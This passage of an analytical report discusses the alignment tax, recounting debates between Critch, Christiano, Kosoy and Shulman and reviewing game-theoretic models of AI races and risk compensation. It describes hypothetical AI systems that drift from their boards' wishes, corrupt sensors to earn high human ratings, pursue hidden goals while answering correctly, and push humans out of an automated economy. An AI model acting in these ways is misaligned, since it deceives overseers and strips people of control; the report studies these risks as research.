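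Such a requirement could itself impose an alignment tax, since a system that always stops when told to will sometimes stop by mistake. The exchange did not establish how large that tax would be. Dai's objection concerns a way in which safe systems might perform worse than unsafe ones, so it is a reason to doubt that researchers can make the alignment tax small, not a reason to think that a small tax would be inadequate.

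### Taxes that come from the values themselves

Kokotajlo devised his distinctions between kinds of competitiveness while thinking about a common fear that a fiercely competitive AI economy would eventually remove everything that is valuable only for its own sake, such as art, philosophy and leisure. He asked whether the same reasoning should make people pessimistic about every plan that relies on aligned AI to compete with unaligned AI.

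Carlsmith examined this worry in *Can goodness compete?*, a talk he gave in San Francisco in July 2025. He distinguished labour from the values that direct it. A parent who hires a security guard to protect their children relies on the guard's labour, but that labour serves the parent's values. Similarly, AI could do all the work in a future economy while human values determined what the work was for. Human values might therefore remain competitive even though human labour would not.

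He also distinguishes between two sources of an alignment tax. Developers may lose performance because it is hard to make an AI pursue a chosen goal, a loss that technical alignment research is meant to reduce. They may also lose performance because of the goal itself. An AI that refuses to lie or to harm bystanders, for example, may lose to one without such scruples, even if its developers instilled exactly the values they wanted. Both losses are part of the alignment tax under this report's definition, but better training methods can remove only the first.

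Carlsmith thinks the hardest case is a competitor with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. An AI that wants paperclips has a reason to conserve a galaxy's resources, because it can turn them into paperclips. A locust-like competitor might burn the whole galaxy to travel to the next one 1 per cent faster. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something else could not copy this strategy without destroying the galaxy.

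Carlsmith contrasts this with competition that leaves everyone worse off. Two countries that build expensive arsenals because they fear each other would both prefer smaller ones, so they have a reason to reach an agreement. Locusts have no such reason, because they want to consume rapidly. Carlsmith therefore concludes that the best futures would probably require people to prevent or restrict some kinds of competition, despite the risks of giving anyone the power to do so.

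How much locusts matter depends partly on whether defenders have the advantage in space. One commenter on the talk thought there was about an 80 per cent chance that they would, and estimated that ignoring locusts entirely would lose roughly 20 per cent of the future's expected value, a large loss but far from the complete defeat of good values. The estimate is a personal judgement about conflict between civilisations, on which there is no direct evidence. Even if technical alignment carried little competitive disadvantage, the locust example shows that it would not guarantee success against every possible competitor, but the example is little evidence of how common such competitors would be.

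### The production web

The 2021 dispute concerned competition among companies on Earth. Critch (2021) began it with *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which contains several versions of a story he calls the production web. In the story, competing companies adopt AI software that manages their business, and those slower to automate fall behind, until highly automated companies trade with one another and can operate without human workers. Goods are plentiful and cheap, but boards and regulators can no longer tell whether the companies are serving humanity. By the time everyone realises that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, nobody can stop them, and they gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

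Critch varies the details of his scenario but reaches the same outcome each time, because competitive pressure to produce favours whoever automates next. In one version the software replaces managers before engineers, and in another it replaces engineers first. Banks may lose their role to digital currencies, or keep it by automating themselves. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to continue regardless of which people, companies or machines carry out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The group will probably get there even if one member wanders off or someone else takes the lead.

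Critch infers that aligning or shutting down particular systems may not be enough to prevent a disaster of this kind. People could try to ensure that every AI and company strongly opposes the marginalisation of humans. They could also reduce the pressure to produce, and introduce more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another. He considers both approaches valuable and arguably necessary.

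Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher on the mathematical theory of alignment, replied that the story seemed to describe ordinary alignment failures. She argued that the management software was not aligned with the people who owned or used it. Christiano agreed. He said a company aligned with its shareholders would also automate, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as possible. Competition might explain why such companies produced so much, but he didn't see why they would stop using the proceeds to benefit their shareholders, or why they would let their shareholders suffocate. He asked why an aligned AI chief executive that saw the danger would not discuss it with its board.

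### Threshold or matter of degree

Critch answered by describing how the relationship between the board and its AI chief executive might deteriorate. At first they meet regularly, and the board corrects the AI's course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead because competitors are doing the same. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to agree on a limit. Critch suggested that antitrust law might be one obstacle.

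Time spent in these meetings is an alignment tax, because a company that skips them can act faster. Critch acknowledged that making alignment easier, cheaper or faster would make the trade-off less tempting for companies. He still thought an additional researcher would do more good by working on how companies and countries could reach agreements.

Christiano replied that the chief executive in this account was clearly misaligned. To him, an AI that keeps its board satisfied day to day while drifting from what the board's members really want is a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent. He also thought this would happen if companies deployed existing machine-learning systems in this role without any progress on alignment.

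Part of the disagreement was about the word "aligned". Critch took alignment to be a matter of degree and thought it dangerous to treat a nearly aligned system as perfectly aligned. He observed that 1 multiplied by itself a million times is still 1, but 0.9999 is not (the result is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, practically zero). On this view, a long series of small compromises could leave almost nothing of what people originally wanted.

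The calculation applies only if every shortfall compounds and nobody corrects it. A faithful AI might notice that it had misunderstood its owner and ask for clarification, so its errors might not compound. Critch recognised that sufficiently well-aligned systems might improve towards perfect alignment, but he doubted that a system that started far from it could reach it. He also thought whether a system was close enough might depend on how other people and institutions were bargaining.

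Christiano was willing to speak of degrees of alignment, but he said that the systems in Critch's story fell far short of being aligned, because they knew they could do something much better for their owners. Another participant suggested that the disagreement might depend on how much work the meetings involved. In that participant's view, the AI would have only a slight tendency to drift if a small team could check it in a couple of days, but it would be severely misaligned if the checks took a large part of the effort that had gone into training it.

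The alignment tax explains much of the production web, whether alignment is a threshold or a matter of degree. If an AI counts as aligned only when it remains faithful without constant supervision, the companies have failed to align their systems, and lowering the tax is an obvious remedy. If alignment is a matter of degree, each company decides how far to align its systems, and competition leads them all to do too little. A lower tax would still help, but perhaps not enough, because a company might choose a slightly less faithful system whenever this gave it an advantage.

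Christiano thought Critch's story conflicted with Critch's earlier claim that reliability was the dominant factor in decisions to deploy technology. He found it odd that companies that cared so much about reliability would adopt systems that eventually stopped paying their shareholders. Critch replied that a product only has to meet a certain threshold of reliability. He expected companies to require systems that gave them a competitive advantage, but not systems reliable enough to preserve humanity when everyone used them. The two did not settle this point, and Critch noted that confidentiality agreements covered much of the relevant information about company policy.

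### The size of the overhead

Christiano thought the most important difference between them was quantitative. He believed the overhead of achieving human values was extremely low unless single-single alignment turned out to be hard. He used "overhead" to mean whatever competitive advantage a company or society gives up by protecting human interests. If this loss is tiny, competition will take a very long time to eliminate those who accept it.

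Christiano illustrated this with an example about saving. Suppose people save 99 per cent on average, and one person saves only 95 per cent and spends the rest on things they value. He said that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, this person's share of it would have fallen by about half.

If wealth grows at a rate proportional to saving, the person's growth rate is 95/99 of the average. While the economy grows 10,000 times, their wealth grows 10,000^(95/99) times, or about 6,900 times, so their share falls to about 69 per cent of its original size. Alternatively, suppose the person carries forward 95/99 as much as the average saver each time the economy doubles. Growth of 10,000 times takes about 13.3 doublings, and (95/99)^13.3 is about 0.58, so they keep about 58 per cent of their original share. Both methods give a smaller loss than Christiano's rough figure, which supports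 his argument.

The table applies both methods to people who save less. Each figure is the percentage of their original share that they keep after the economy has grown 10,000-fold, while everyone else saves 99 per cent.

| Personal saving rate | Growth proportional to saving | Gap applied once per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 69% | 58% |
| 90% | 43% | 28% |
| 75% | 11% | 2.5% |

The result also depends on what the savings percentages apply to. If they referred to the part of their entire wealth that people kept each year, and the economy grew by 30 per cent a year, the 95 per cent saver's share would fall to just under a quarter after 35 years. Slower growth would reduce it further, because the saver would make the larger withdrawal in more years before the economy had grown 10,000-fold. Christiano's conclusion therefore holds only if the cost of protecting people is small compared with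 economic growth.

He thought it would be, because an economy thousands of times larger could use a small part of its output to keep people safe and maintain their present quality of life. Governments could also redistribute wealth, and he noted that taxes already move far more money from high savers to low savers than his example would require. Countries with low taxes might gradually pull ahead, but he expected this to have less effect than wars in which one side seized the other's property.

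The spending in this example is separate from the technical burden of alignment, since the person's AI could be perfectly faithful and as capable as everyone else's. It resembles the loss that Carlsmith attributes to the content of a system's values. Christiano argues that this loss is small enough for society to bear, so the difficulty of alignment is the main thing that could make human values uncompetitive.

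Critch agreed that supporting humans would take few resources in the long run, but thought groups that ignored human values could gain an important advantage early on. He imagined two cultures with advanced AI that both initially want to preserve human values. In one, a subculture starts to favour efficiency and power over everything else. The change is too gradual to prompt an agreement between the two cultures' leaders. The subculture makes its side more productive, and the other side tolerates a similar group to keep up. Eventually both cultures lose control to people and companies that have no interest in preserving humanity.

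Christiano asked why the subculture specialising in production would win, since people who cared about human flourishing could also invest their money and use it to gain influence. Critch answered with an idea he credited to Dai, that groups with uniform values may coordinate better than groups whose members want different things. If so, the parts of each society that specialise in production might cooperate so well with one another that they overwhelm the societies they came from.

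Christiano tested this idea on American and Chinese companies that make the same product. An American company that gave its discoveries to Chinese competitors would do worse than one that sold them, so competition would not favour giving them away. Selling them would also benefit the United States, so the industry would have no reason to side with its Chinese counterpart against its own country. Critch replied that two companies could still make deals that benefited them both, and that competition might favour the departments that were fastest and best at making them, even if those departments cared less about humans.

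Critch's reply is plausible, but he does not explain why the owners of aligned companies could not make equally good deals. His argument works only if concern for human welfare makes an organisation more than trivially slower or harder to bargain with. The participants gave no evidence of how large that handicap would be. Their estimates of the overhead therefore reflected different expectations about future institutions, and the savings example could not show whose expectations were right.

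### Competing with rivals that are already unaligned

Kosoy agreed that a world with many AI systems might require additional technical research for some purposes. Systems faithful to different owners might still interact in ways that made all of them worse off. Aligned AI might also have to compete with unaligned AI already deployed, "meaning that safety must not come on expense of capability". This is the strictest form of the competitiveness requirement, in which the alignment tax must be zero.

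She suspected that nobody could satisfy it. If so, she saw no alternative to giving aligned systems a significant head start over all unaligned ones. Her position supports part of the reply to the neglect charge, because the presence of rivals changes what she requires of a safe method. But gaining and keeping that head start would depend on what companies and governments decide, as well as on how good alignment methods are.

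Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of advanced AI, thought that the great powers could bear a large alignment tax. He pointed out that the United States had a GDP of more than $20 trillion and China more than $14 trillion, and that computing and AI were even more concentrated than the economy as a whole. He also argued that governments regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than preventing human extinction. In his view, the major powers were few enough to negotiate with one another, and they could force everyone else to slow down while staying ahead of smaller competitors.

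Shulman assumed that AI advisers would be aligned well enough not to lie to the governments they serve. Such advisers would warn leaders that unregulated competition was likely to kill everyone, including them. He expected leaders to respond as they had to the danger of nuclear war, because their own lives would be at stake. He thought competitive pressure was dangerous mainly because it could lead people to give poorly aligned systems too much freedom, so aligning each AI reasonably well with its user would remove most of the risk. He made an exception for a future in which AI let tiny companies or countries match the military or technological power of the largest states before those states could prevent it.

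Critch was less confident that the major powers would restrain themselves. He saw at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction this century through a race between two or more cultures, and no more than about a 3 per cent chance of a disaster in which a single power took over the world. Shulman accepted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, though he thought it unlikely.

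Another commenter described how a war might start even if no AI seriously disobeyed and no leader knew the danger. Two governments delegate military decisions to AI systems that mostly try to do what the governments want but are bad at bargaining. The systems sincerely recommend commitments to retaliate, and the governments accept the advice because the same systems have been reliable in other fields. A crisis triggers the commitments, and the war moves too quickly for anyone to intervene.

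Shulman found it implausible that governments would hand over such decisions completely and irreversibly to incompetent systems. He expected an AI with so much responsibility to be reasonably good at forecasting the danger. The commenter replied that leaders could misjudge a system's competence, especially if competition discouraged thorough testing, and that research on cooperation might be what allowed them to judge it correctly.

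The systems in this war are aligned by Christiano's definition, but they fail because they misunderstand their opponents. A lower alignment tax would not help their owners unless the systems were also competent at negotiation. Comparing their ordinary performance with that of unaligned systems might not reveal this weakness.

### Where an additional researcher should work

Critch and Christiano might have recommended different research even if they had agreed on the size of each risk, because the best use of an additional researcher depends on how much progress that person could make as well as on the importance of the problem. Critch argued that a new researcher like Christiano would do more good by studying problems with many agents and many stakeholders, though he did not want existing alignment researchers to change fields.

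Christiano initially took Critch to mean that companies would work hard on alignment anyway, so extra researchers would add little. Critch said this was not quite his reason. He thought relations among companies and countries would strongly influence what those organisations wanted their AI to do, so research on these relations would affect how they used any progress in alignment. He also said he would reconsider if large technology companies stopped trying to make their systems do what they wanted.

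Christiano thought that the difficulty of alignment was the main source of overhead, and that alignment research was the easiest way to reduce it. He was sceptical of most of the technical work on coordination that Critch recommended. He expected cooperation among reasonably well-aligned systems to be much like cooperation among humans, so he preferred research on the coordination problems of existing institutions to multi-agent reinforcement learning or computational social choice. Critch also valued work with existing institutions, but thought that Christiano underestimated what technology could contribute. He gave the modest example of blockchain contracts, which had changed how some people cooperate.

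Kosoy suggested that people could leave part of the problem to AI. If each system were aligned with its owner, the owners could ask their systems to design more cooperative successors. The systems would have a reason to do this if they thought competitors might do the same, since cooperative systems can make deals that benefit both sides. Shulman also expected capable aligned systems to be able to research cooperation themselves, but he thought the more important coordination problems would come earlier, among the humans developing AI.

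Delegating the problem would work only if aligned systems arrived in time and their owners chose to use them for this purpose. The boards in Critch's account had intelligent advice but lacked an agreement that would protect each of them from losing ground to the others. A capable AI might find such an agreement, but the boards would still have to accept it and trust their competitors to comply. Kosoy thought it plausible that solving single-single alignment would be enough, but she still called for more research on these questions.

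Critch and Christiano did agree that progress on alignment and on cooperation complemented each other. Shah, who compared Critch's story with a similar one by Christiano, thought that failures of alignment and of cooperation both made such disasters plausible, and that solving either problem would make them much less so. He leaned slightly towards alignment for additional technical research, but thought that a particular person's interest in one subject over the other mattered more than the difference between the two.

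## What models of AI races say about lowering the tax

Critch and Christiano disagreed about how much lowering the alignment tax would achieve, but both assumed it would help. The reply to the neglect charge needs the same assumption, because competitive alignment methods do little good if developers respond to them by taking bigger risks. Economists and other theorists have examined this assumption with game-theoretic models, in which each developer decides how careful to be based on what its rivals will do. They usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own choice.

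### Racing to the precipice

Much of this work follows *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models *n* teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of precautions *s* between 0 (none) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins the race. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

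A team's payoff is 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds. Here *e* measures enmity, from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

A team loses points by taking precautions, so the model contains an alignment tax, although Armstrong and colleagues don't use the term. Skimping on precautions often changes who wins when μ is small but rarely when μ is large, because teams then differ much more in capability. Doubling μ therefore has the same effect as halving the points a team loses by taking precautions.

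The equilibrium is simplest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its precautions, *s*, by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*). The risk of disaster is then 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*.

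The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to teams with maximum enmity (*e* = 1).

| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 2 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 33% | 83% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

A lower tax reduces the risk in every row, and Armstrong and colleagues report that this holds throughout their model. They suggest directing research towards approaches with "little return to risk-taking", which resembles Christiano's idea of advancing the algorithms that are easiest to align.

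Adding teams usually increases the risk. The exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that the race also became more dangerous when every team knew the others' capabilities, because the leader then takes fewer precautions the closer its nearest rival is. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager cite later research in which publishing capabilities instead reduces risk, unless the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

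*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some behavioural evidence that a player's position in a race matters. In its game, people who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and players also responded to what their opponent had just done. The players were not running AI companies, so the experiment supports the direction of the effect among real developers but not its size.

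In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams choose their precautions but not their capability. The model therefore leaves out the possibility that teams would respond to a lower alignment tax by using the safer technology to build something more powerful.

### Compute prices and the safety tax

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let developers choose both safety and performance. They describe the trade-off between the two as an example of what Christiano calls a safety tax. In their model, each developer buys computing power, or compute, and divides it between performance and safety:

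- Performance is *p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^β, where *X*ₚ is the compute that goes into performance.
- Safety is *s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^α × *p*^(−θ), where *X*ₛ is the compute that goes into safety.

*A* and *B* measure productivity, while α and β determine how quickly safety and performance grow with compute. The last parameter, θ, measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises, and Jensen and colleagues interpret a high θ as a large safety tax.

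A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. Its probability of avoiding causing a disaster is *s*/(1 + *s*), which is 50 per cent when *s* = 1 and 75 per cent when *s* = 3. In the main version of the model, if any developer causes a disaster, no developer gets the prize and each loses a further amount *d*.

Jensen and colleagues asked whether more expensive compute would make developers safer. With identical developers, it does if and only if θ is greater than α/β, because doubling both kinds of compute multiplies *s* by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5, this doubling raises *s* by 41 per cent when θ is 0 but lowers it by 29 per cent when θ is 2. In the second case, the risk from added performance outweighs the benefit of added safety work, so a government that wanted less risk would prefer compute to be expensive.

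In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, depending on whether the market is above or below a critical size.

Jensen and colleagues also find that a small compute subsidy for one developer can increase the risk. If the subsidy is large enough, however, its competitors can barely compete, and the favoured developer can use its cheap compute to become almost perfectly safe. It is then in the same position as the lone developer with a secure lead in the first step of the reply. Jensen and colleagues note that the result depends on the prize being fixed. It might fail for a developer that wanted advanced AI sooner for its own sake, like the impatient monopolist that Christiano's remarks to 80,000 Hours allow for.

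These results come from solving the model numerically for many combinations of parameters, so they are not proofs. The paper also has little evidence about how safety improves with compute, and cites two studies of language models in support of the formula.

### A contest between two developers

Alignment research is meant to lower the price of safety without lowering the price of performance. The essay *Safety and performance with competing managers* contains a simpler version of the model in which these prices can vary separately. The following illustration uses invented prices.

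Two identical developers buy safety and performance directly. A disaster costs them nothing except the prize, and performance has no effect on the difficulty of safety (θ = 0). If σ is the probability that both avoid causing a disaster, each developer's expected profit is σ times its share of total performance, minus what it spends. At the equilibrium where both developers compete and make the same choices:

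- *s*/(1 + *s*)³ = 2 × the price of safety
- *p* = σ/(4 × the price of performance)

If both prices are 0.05, *s* is about 1.42 and *p* about 1.73. Each developer has a 59 per cent chance of avoiding a disaster, so the chance that both do is about 35 per cent and the risk of a disaster is about 65 per cent. If the price of safety falls to 0.025, *s* rises to 2.85 and *p* to 2.74, and the risk falls to 45 per cent.

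Each developer spends about 0.07 on safety both before and after the price falls, but the same money now buys twice as much safety. It also spends 59 per cent more on performance, because the prize is more likely to survive and is therefore worth more effort to win. Here θ is 0, so the extra performance does not make safety harder. The second row of the table shows what happens when it does (θ = 1.5), with α and β both equal to 1.

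| Effect of performance on safety | Both prices 0.05 | Safety 0.025, performance 0.05 | Both prices 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (θ = 0) | 65% risk | 45% risk | 45% risk |
| Makes safety harder (θ = 1.5) | 45% risk | 41% risk | 47% risk |

The changes within each row are more informative than the starting risks, which are not comparable between rows because θ also affects how much a given level of safety costs. When performance makes safety harder, halving the price of safety reduces the risk by only about 4 percentage points instead of 20, because the developers increase performance by 42 per cent. Halving both prices increases the risk, as the condition θ > α/β implies.

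A high θ therefore reverses the effect of making compute cheaper, but not the effect of making only safety cheaper. A lower alignment tax would increase the risk only if developers responded to it more strongly than they do in this contest.

### When a safer technology invites more risk

People sometimes respond to a safer technology by using it more dangerously, which economists call risk compensation. In *Notes on risk compensation*, Trammell cites Sam Peltzman's 1975 study, which concluded that drivers largely cancelled out the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously. He then shows that the same could happen with AI even if there were only one laboratory.

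The laboratory in his model chooses how capable to make its AI but does no safety work of its own. Outside researchers provide an amount of safety *S*. The probability of surviving a system of capability *C* is e^(−*C*/*S*), so better safety research makes a system of any capability less dangerous. If people survive, the laboratory's payoff is *C* + *k*, where *k* is how much better its staff think life without AI would be than a catastrophe. The laboratory does best by choosing *C* = *S* − *k*, or by building no AI if *S* is less than *k*.

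If *k* is 0, the laboratory increases capability exactly in step with safety, and the chance of survival stays at 37 per cent however much the researchers achieve. If *k* is 1, safety research lowers the chance of survival. When *S* is 1, the laboratory builds nothing and everyone survives, but the chance of survival falls to 61 per cent when *S* is 2 and 47 per cent when *S* is 4. Similarly, Trammell points out that fewer aeroplanes would crash today if they were still as dangerous as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, because nobody would fly.

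This result requires that the laboratory cannot itself buy safety and always wants more capability. If the benefits of capability are limited, Trammell expects safety work to increase accidents at first and then reduce them, as later improvements to aeroplanes reduced crashes. He does not claim to know how large risk compensation is for AI.

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and three colleagues studied risk compensation among competitors in their safety-performance tradeoff model. The research group Modeling Cooperation built an interactive version, and its post *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a case in which a breakthrough lets companies align many of their systems with little loss of performance. The companies may then deploy more powerful and riskier systems than before to outcompete one another, which can cancel the whole benefit of the breakthrough.

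Once the companies reach a level of performance that is too expensive to exceed, they can no longer do this, and every further improvement in safety reduces the risk. Companies that care little about safety may already be at this limit, so a small reduction in the alignment tax can help more with them than with cautious companies that still have room to increase performance. For the cautious companies, only a large reduction is sure to help. The model is therefore a reason to prefer a very low tax to a moderately low one, and Christiano's Arbital essay gives a different reason for the same preference.

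A breakthrough can even increase the total risk, but only if it works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers these assumptions quite restrictive and thinks the result is highly unlikely to apply in practice.

### How much of the gain a faster race takes back

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates the offset for an imagined race among three laboratories. The race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At the start, each laboratory uses half of its compute to make AI more capable and 5 per cent for safety research. The race takes 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. Gan takes both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calls them illustrative.

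If a month of safety research becomes 25 per cent more productive, the laboratories increase the share of compute they devote to capability from 50 to 61 per cent. The risk then falls from 75 to 66 per cent, whereas it would fall to 63 per cent if they kept to the same pace. Doubling the productivity of safety research lowers the risk to 44 per cent, compared with 32 per cent at the original pace. In the cases Gan reports, the faster race cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the reduction in risk that an unchanged pace would bring.

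Most of the benefit therefore remains in this model, but coordination reduces the risk much more. If a common rule held all three laboratories to the same pace, chosen to be best for them jointly, the risk would be about 6 per cent without any improvement in safety research, and the race would take 69 months. The laboratories in Gan's model cannot choose how much safety research to do and earn nothing from customers during the race, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

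Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, treat the cost of safety as a delay, much as Yudkowsky did. In their model, two firms can advance at any speed up to 1, while the safe level of capability rises at a slower speed *g*. A firm that wants to avoid all risk can go no faster than *g* once it reaches that level, so the tax shrinks as *g* approaches 1.

A higher *g* makes it easier for the firms to restrain themselves without government intervention. But when the danger rises in proportion to how far the leading firm is beyond the safe level, a race can still be an equilibrium even if *g* is almost 1, provided the danger is low enough. When *g* is that high, though, the firms move beyond the safe level slowly. At *g* = 0.9, for example, they do so at a tenth of their maximum speed.

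Fudenberg and Koh also found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This is a reason to favour transparency, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice* the risk is lowest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are.

Theorists also disagree about whether fear of catastrophe slows a race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which uses the term "alignment tax" for safety testing that slows a developer down, reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, a catastrophe harms the winner and the loser alike, so its size does not affect the incentive to come first. If a country also regards second place as infinitely bad, it will refuse any tax above zero, so lowering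 the tax will not change its behaviour unless the tax falls to zero.

### Liability, reputation and regulation

Developers may also invest in safety because customers, courts or governments give them a reason to. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) examines these incentives. According to the paper, developing AI safely can require testing, reduce performance, delay release and lead a company not to build some products. But selling an unsafe product can drive away customers, damage the company's reputation and lead to lawsuits or burdensome regulation.

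The two-developer contest can show how liability might compare with a lower tax. Suppose safety still costs 0.05, but a disaster now costs each developer a further half of the prize (*d* = 0.5). In equilibrium, *s*/(1 + *s*)³ equals the price of safety divided by (0.5 + *d*), which is 0.05, as it was when the price of safety fell by half. The developers therefore choose the same safety and performance as in that case, and the risk is again 45 per cent. But they would now expect to lose money and might prefer to leave the race, which the model does not allow.

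Askell and colleagues doubted that existing incentives were strong enough for AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and if they find out only through accidents, people may already have been seriously harmed. A company also has too little reason to prevent harm to people who are not its customers, unless the law makes it pay. They gave the example of facial recognition, where Microsoft had called for regulation requiring companies to take precautions against misuse.

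"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" (Askell et al., 2019) argues that companies are more likely to cooperate on safety when they trust one another and when they all gain from cooperation or lose from its failure. They are also more likely to cooperate when a company loses little by being careful while others are not, and gains little by being careless while others are careful. A lower alignment tax reduces both that loss and that gain, so it can support an agreement on safety even where it would not be enough on its own to make companies careful.

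Askell and colleagues acknowledged that their pessimistic scenarios assume at least a moderate advantage for whoever moves first. Later entrants can sometimes do better by learning from the leader. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) likewise found that competition can cause companies to deploy AI too early, but can also make them wait while their rivals experiment. The alignment tax matters less when companies are waiting for one another than when they are racing.

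### Models and the choice of alignment research

In these models, a lower tax reduces risk under some conditions, but under others developers give up some or all of the safety benefit. The models don't show how large either effect would be in reality, because that depends on quantities nobody has measured, such as θ, *k* and the value of coming first. The case for lowering the tax is strongest if developers can't easily respond by building more dangerous capabilities, or if something else limits their speed.

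Alignment researchers were involved in this work from the beginning. According to MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded, Shulman contributed to *Racing to the Precipice* while he was a research fellow there. Jensen and colleagues also took the idea of a safety tax from Christiano. Christiano's own calculations on Arbital concern economic growth and do not include developers who respond to one another's choices.

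There is less evidence that researchers used race models to decide which alignment methods to develop. Trammell thought that people concerned with existential risk had given risk compensation relatively little formal attention in public. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a simpler model that did influence research. A Redwood researcher recalls using it in early work on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from causing harm even if they are misaligned. Company staff often complained that safety researchers' suggestions were impractical, and considering how much each precaution would reduce usefulness helped the researcher and a colleague find better suggestions. They treated the alignment tax as a constraint on their designs, but did not need to work out how rival companies would respond.

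## How competitiveness selected among alignment proposals

A researcher designing an alignment method can't know what rival companies will build or how they will respond to safer technology. Christiano therefore compared his methods with a specific design for a powerful AI. In March 2018, he described choosing such a design as an unaligned benchmark, working out how it could cause trouble, and looking for a safer variant that performed almost as well. He wrote that the further aligned systems fell short of the benchmark, the more pressure everyone would face to abandon them and accept the risks of unaligned AI.

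### Matching a dangerous design

Christiano's benchmark has three parts, which developers train at the same time. The first predicts what the AI would observe after each possible action. The second learns from people's ratings to predict how highly they would rate a sequence of actions and observations. The third searches for the sequences likely to be rated highest, as the game-playing program AlphaZero searches for good moves.

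Christiano thought a system like this might decisively outcompete humans if its neural networks were powerful enough, but he expected it to be unsafe. People would rate what the sensors showed them, so the AI could score well by corrupting the sensors, perhaps with help from an outside attacker. The networks might also learn a goal that earned high scores in training but led to disaster later.

A developer without rivals could refuse to build this system, or let it carry out only plans that people could follow step by step. Christiano wanted a safe version that kept nearly all of the benchmark's ability. He planned to use iterated amplification for several parts of it, provided this added no significant overhead.

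Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes the simplest form of amplification, which works as follows:

1. A person answers a question with the help of a model, *M*, for example by splitting the question into smaller ones for *M* to answer.
2. Developers train *M* to imitate the answers that the person and *M* produce together.
3. The person answers harder questions with the improved *M*, and the process repeats.

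Suppose the person always asks ten smaller questions and *M*'s answers are useless at first. After one round, *M* imitates a person working alone. After two rounds, it imitates a person who consults ten others (11 people in total), and after four rounds it imitates a hierarchy of 1,111 people. Without the training step, every answer would take the work of all 1,111 people.

A very patient developer might prefer the real hierarchy, because people would do all the thinking. Training makes the method practical but creates the risk that *M* will produce the right answers while pursuing a goal of its own. In Hubinger's version, the person and *M* therefore regularly look for signs of deception together.

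The inspectors are always at least as capable as the system *M* learned to imitate, but *M* can become more capable than that system if it finds a more compact way to do the same work. Hubinger considers this compression necessary for the method to be competitive, so the demand for efficiency weakens one of the method's safety guarantees. He also lets *M* stand in for the person some of the time. If it did so in 99 cases out of 100, developers would need only a hundredth of the human labour.

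In the comments on Kokotajlo's essay about competitiveness, two participants disagreed about how well amplification meets the requirement. One thought it had the best combination of cost, date and performance of any proposal they had heard of. The other replied that the best current implementation would "neither be competitive nor scalably aligned".

### Turning any AI into an aligned one

In an earlier discussion with Jessica Taylor and Wei Dai, Christiano said he was looking for a way to turn any AI into an aligned AI. Taylor called the systems he had in mind "messy", because developers find them by automatic search, without first understanding how they reason. Researchers at MIRI preferred to work towards "principled" AI, whose design would follow from a theory of intelligence.

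One of Christiano's reasons for starting with messy AI, as summarised by Taylor, depends on competition. Safety researchers are a small minority of AI researchers, so they are unlikely to discover better ways of making AI capable. Aligned systems will therefore fall behind unless they use whatever technology already works best.

Researchers can start by asking why an unaligned system is competent, and then either build an aligned system that is competent for the same reason or find a fundamental obstacle to doing so. For example, a system may be competent because its training adjusts a network until it scores well on a measure of competence. An aligned version would use the same kind of training, but with a measure of both competence and alignment.

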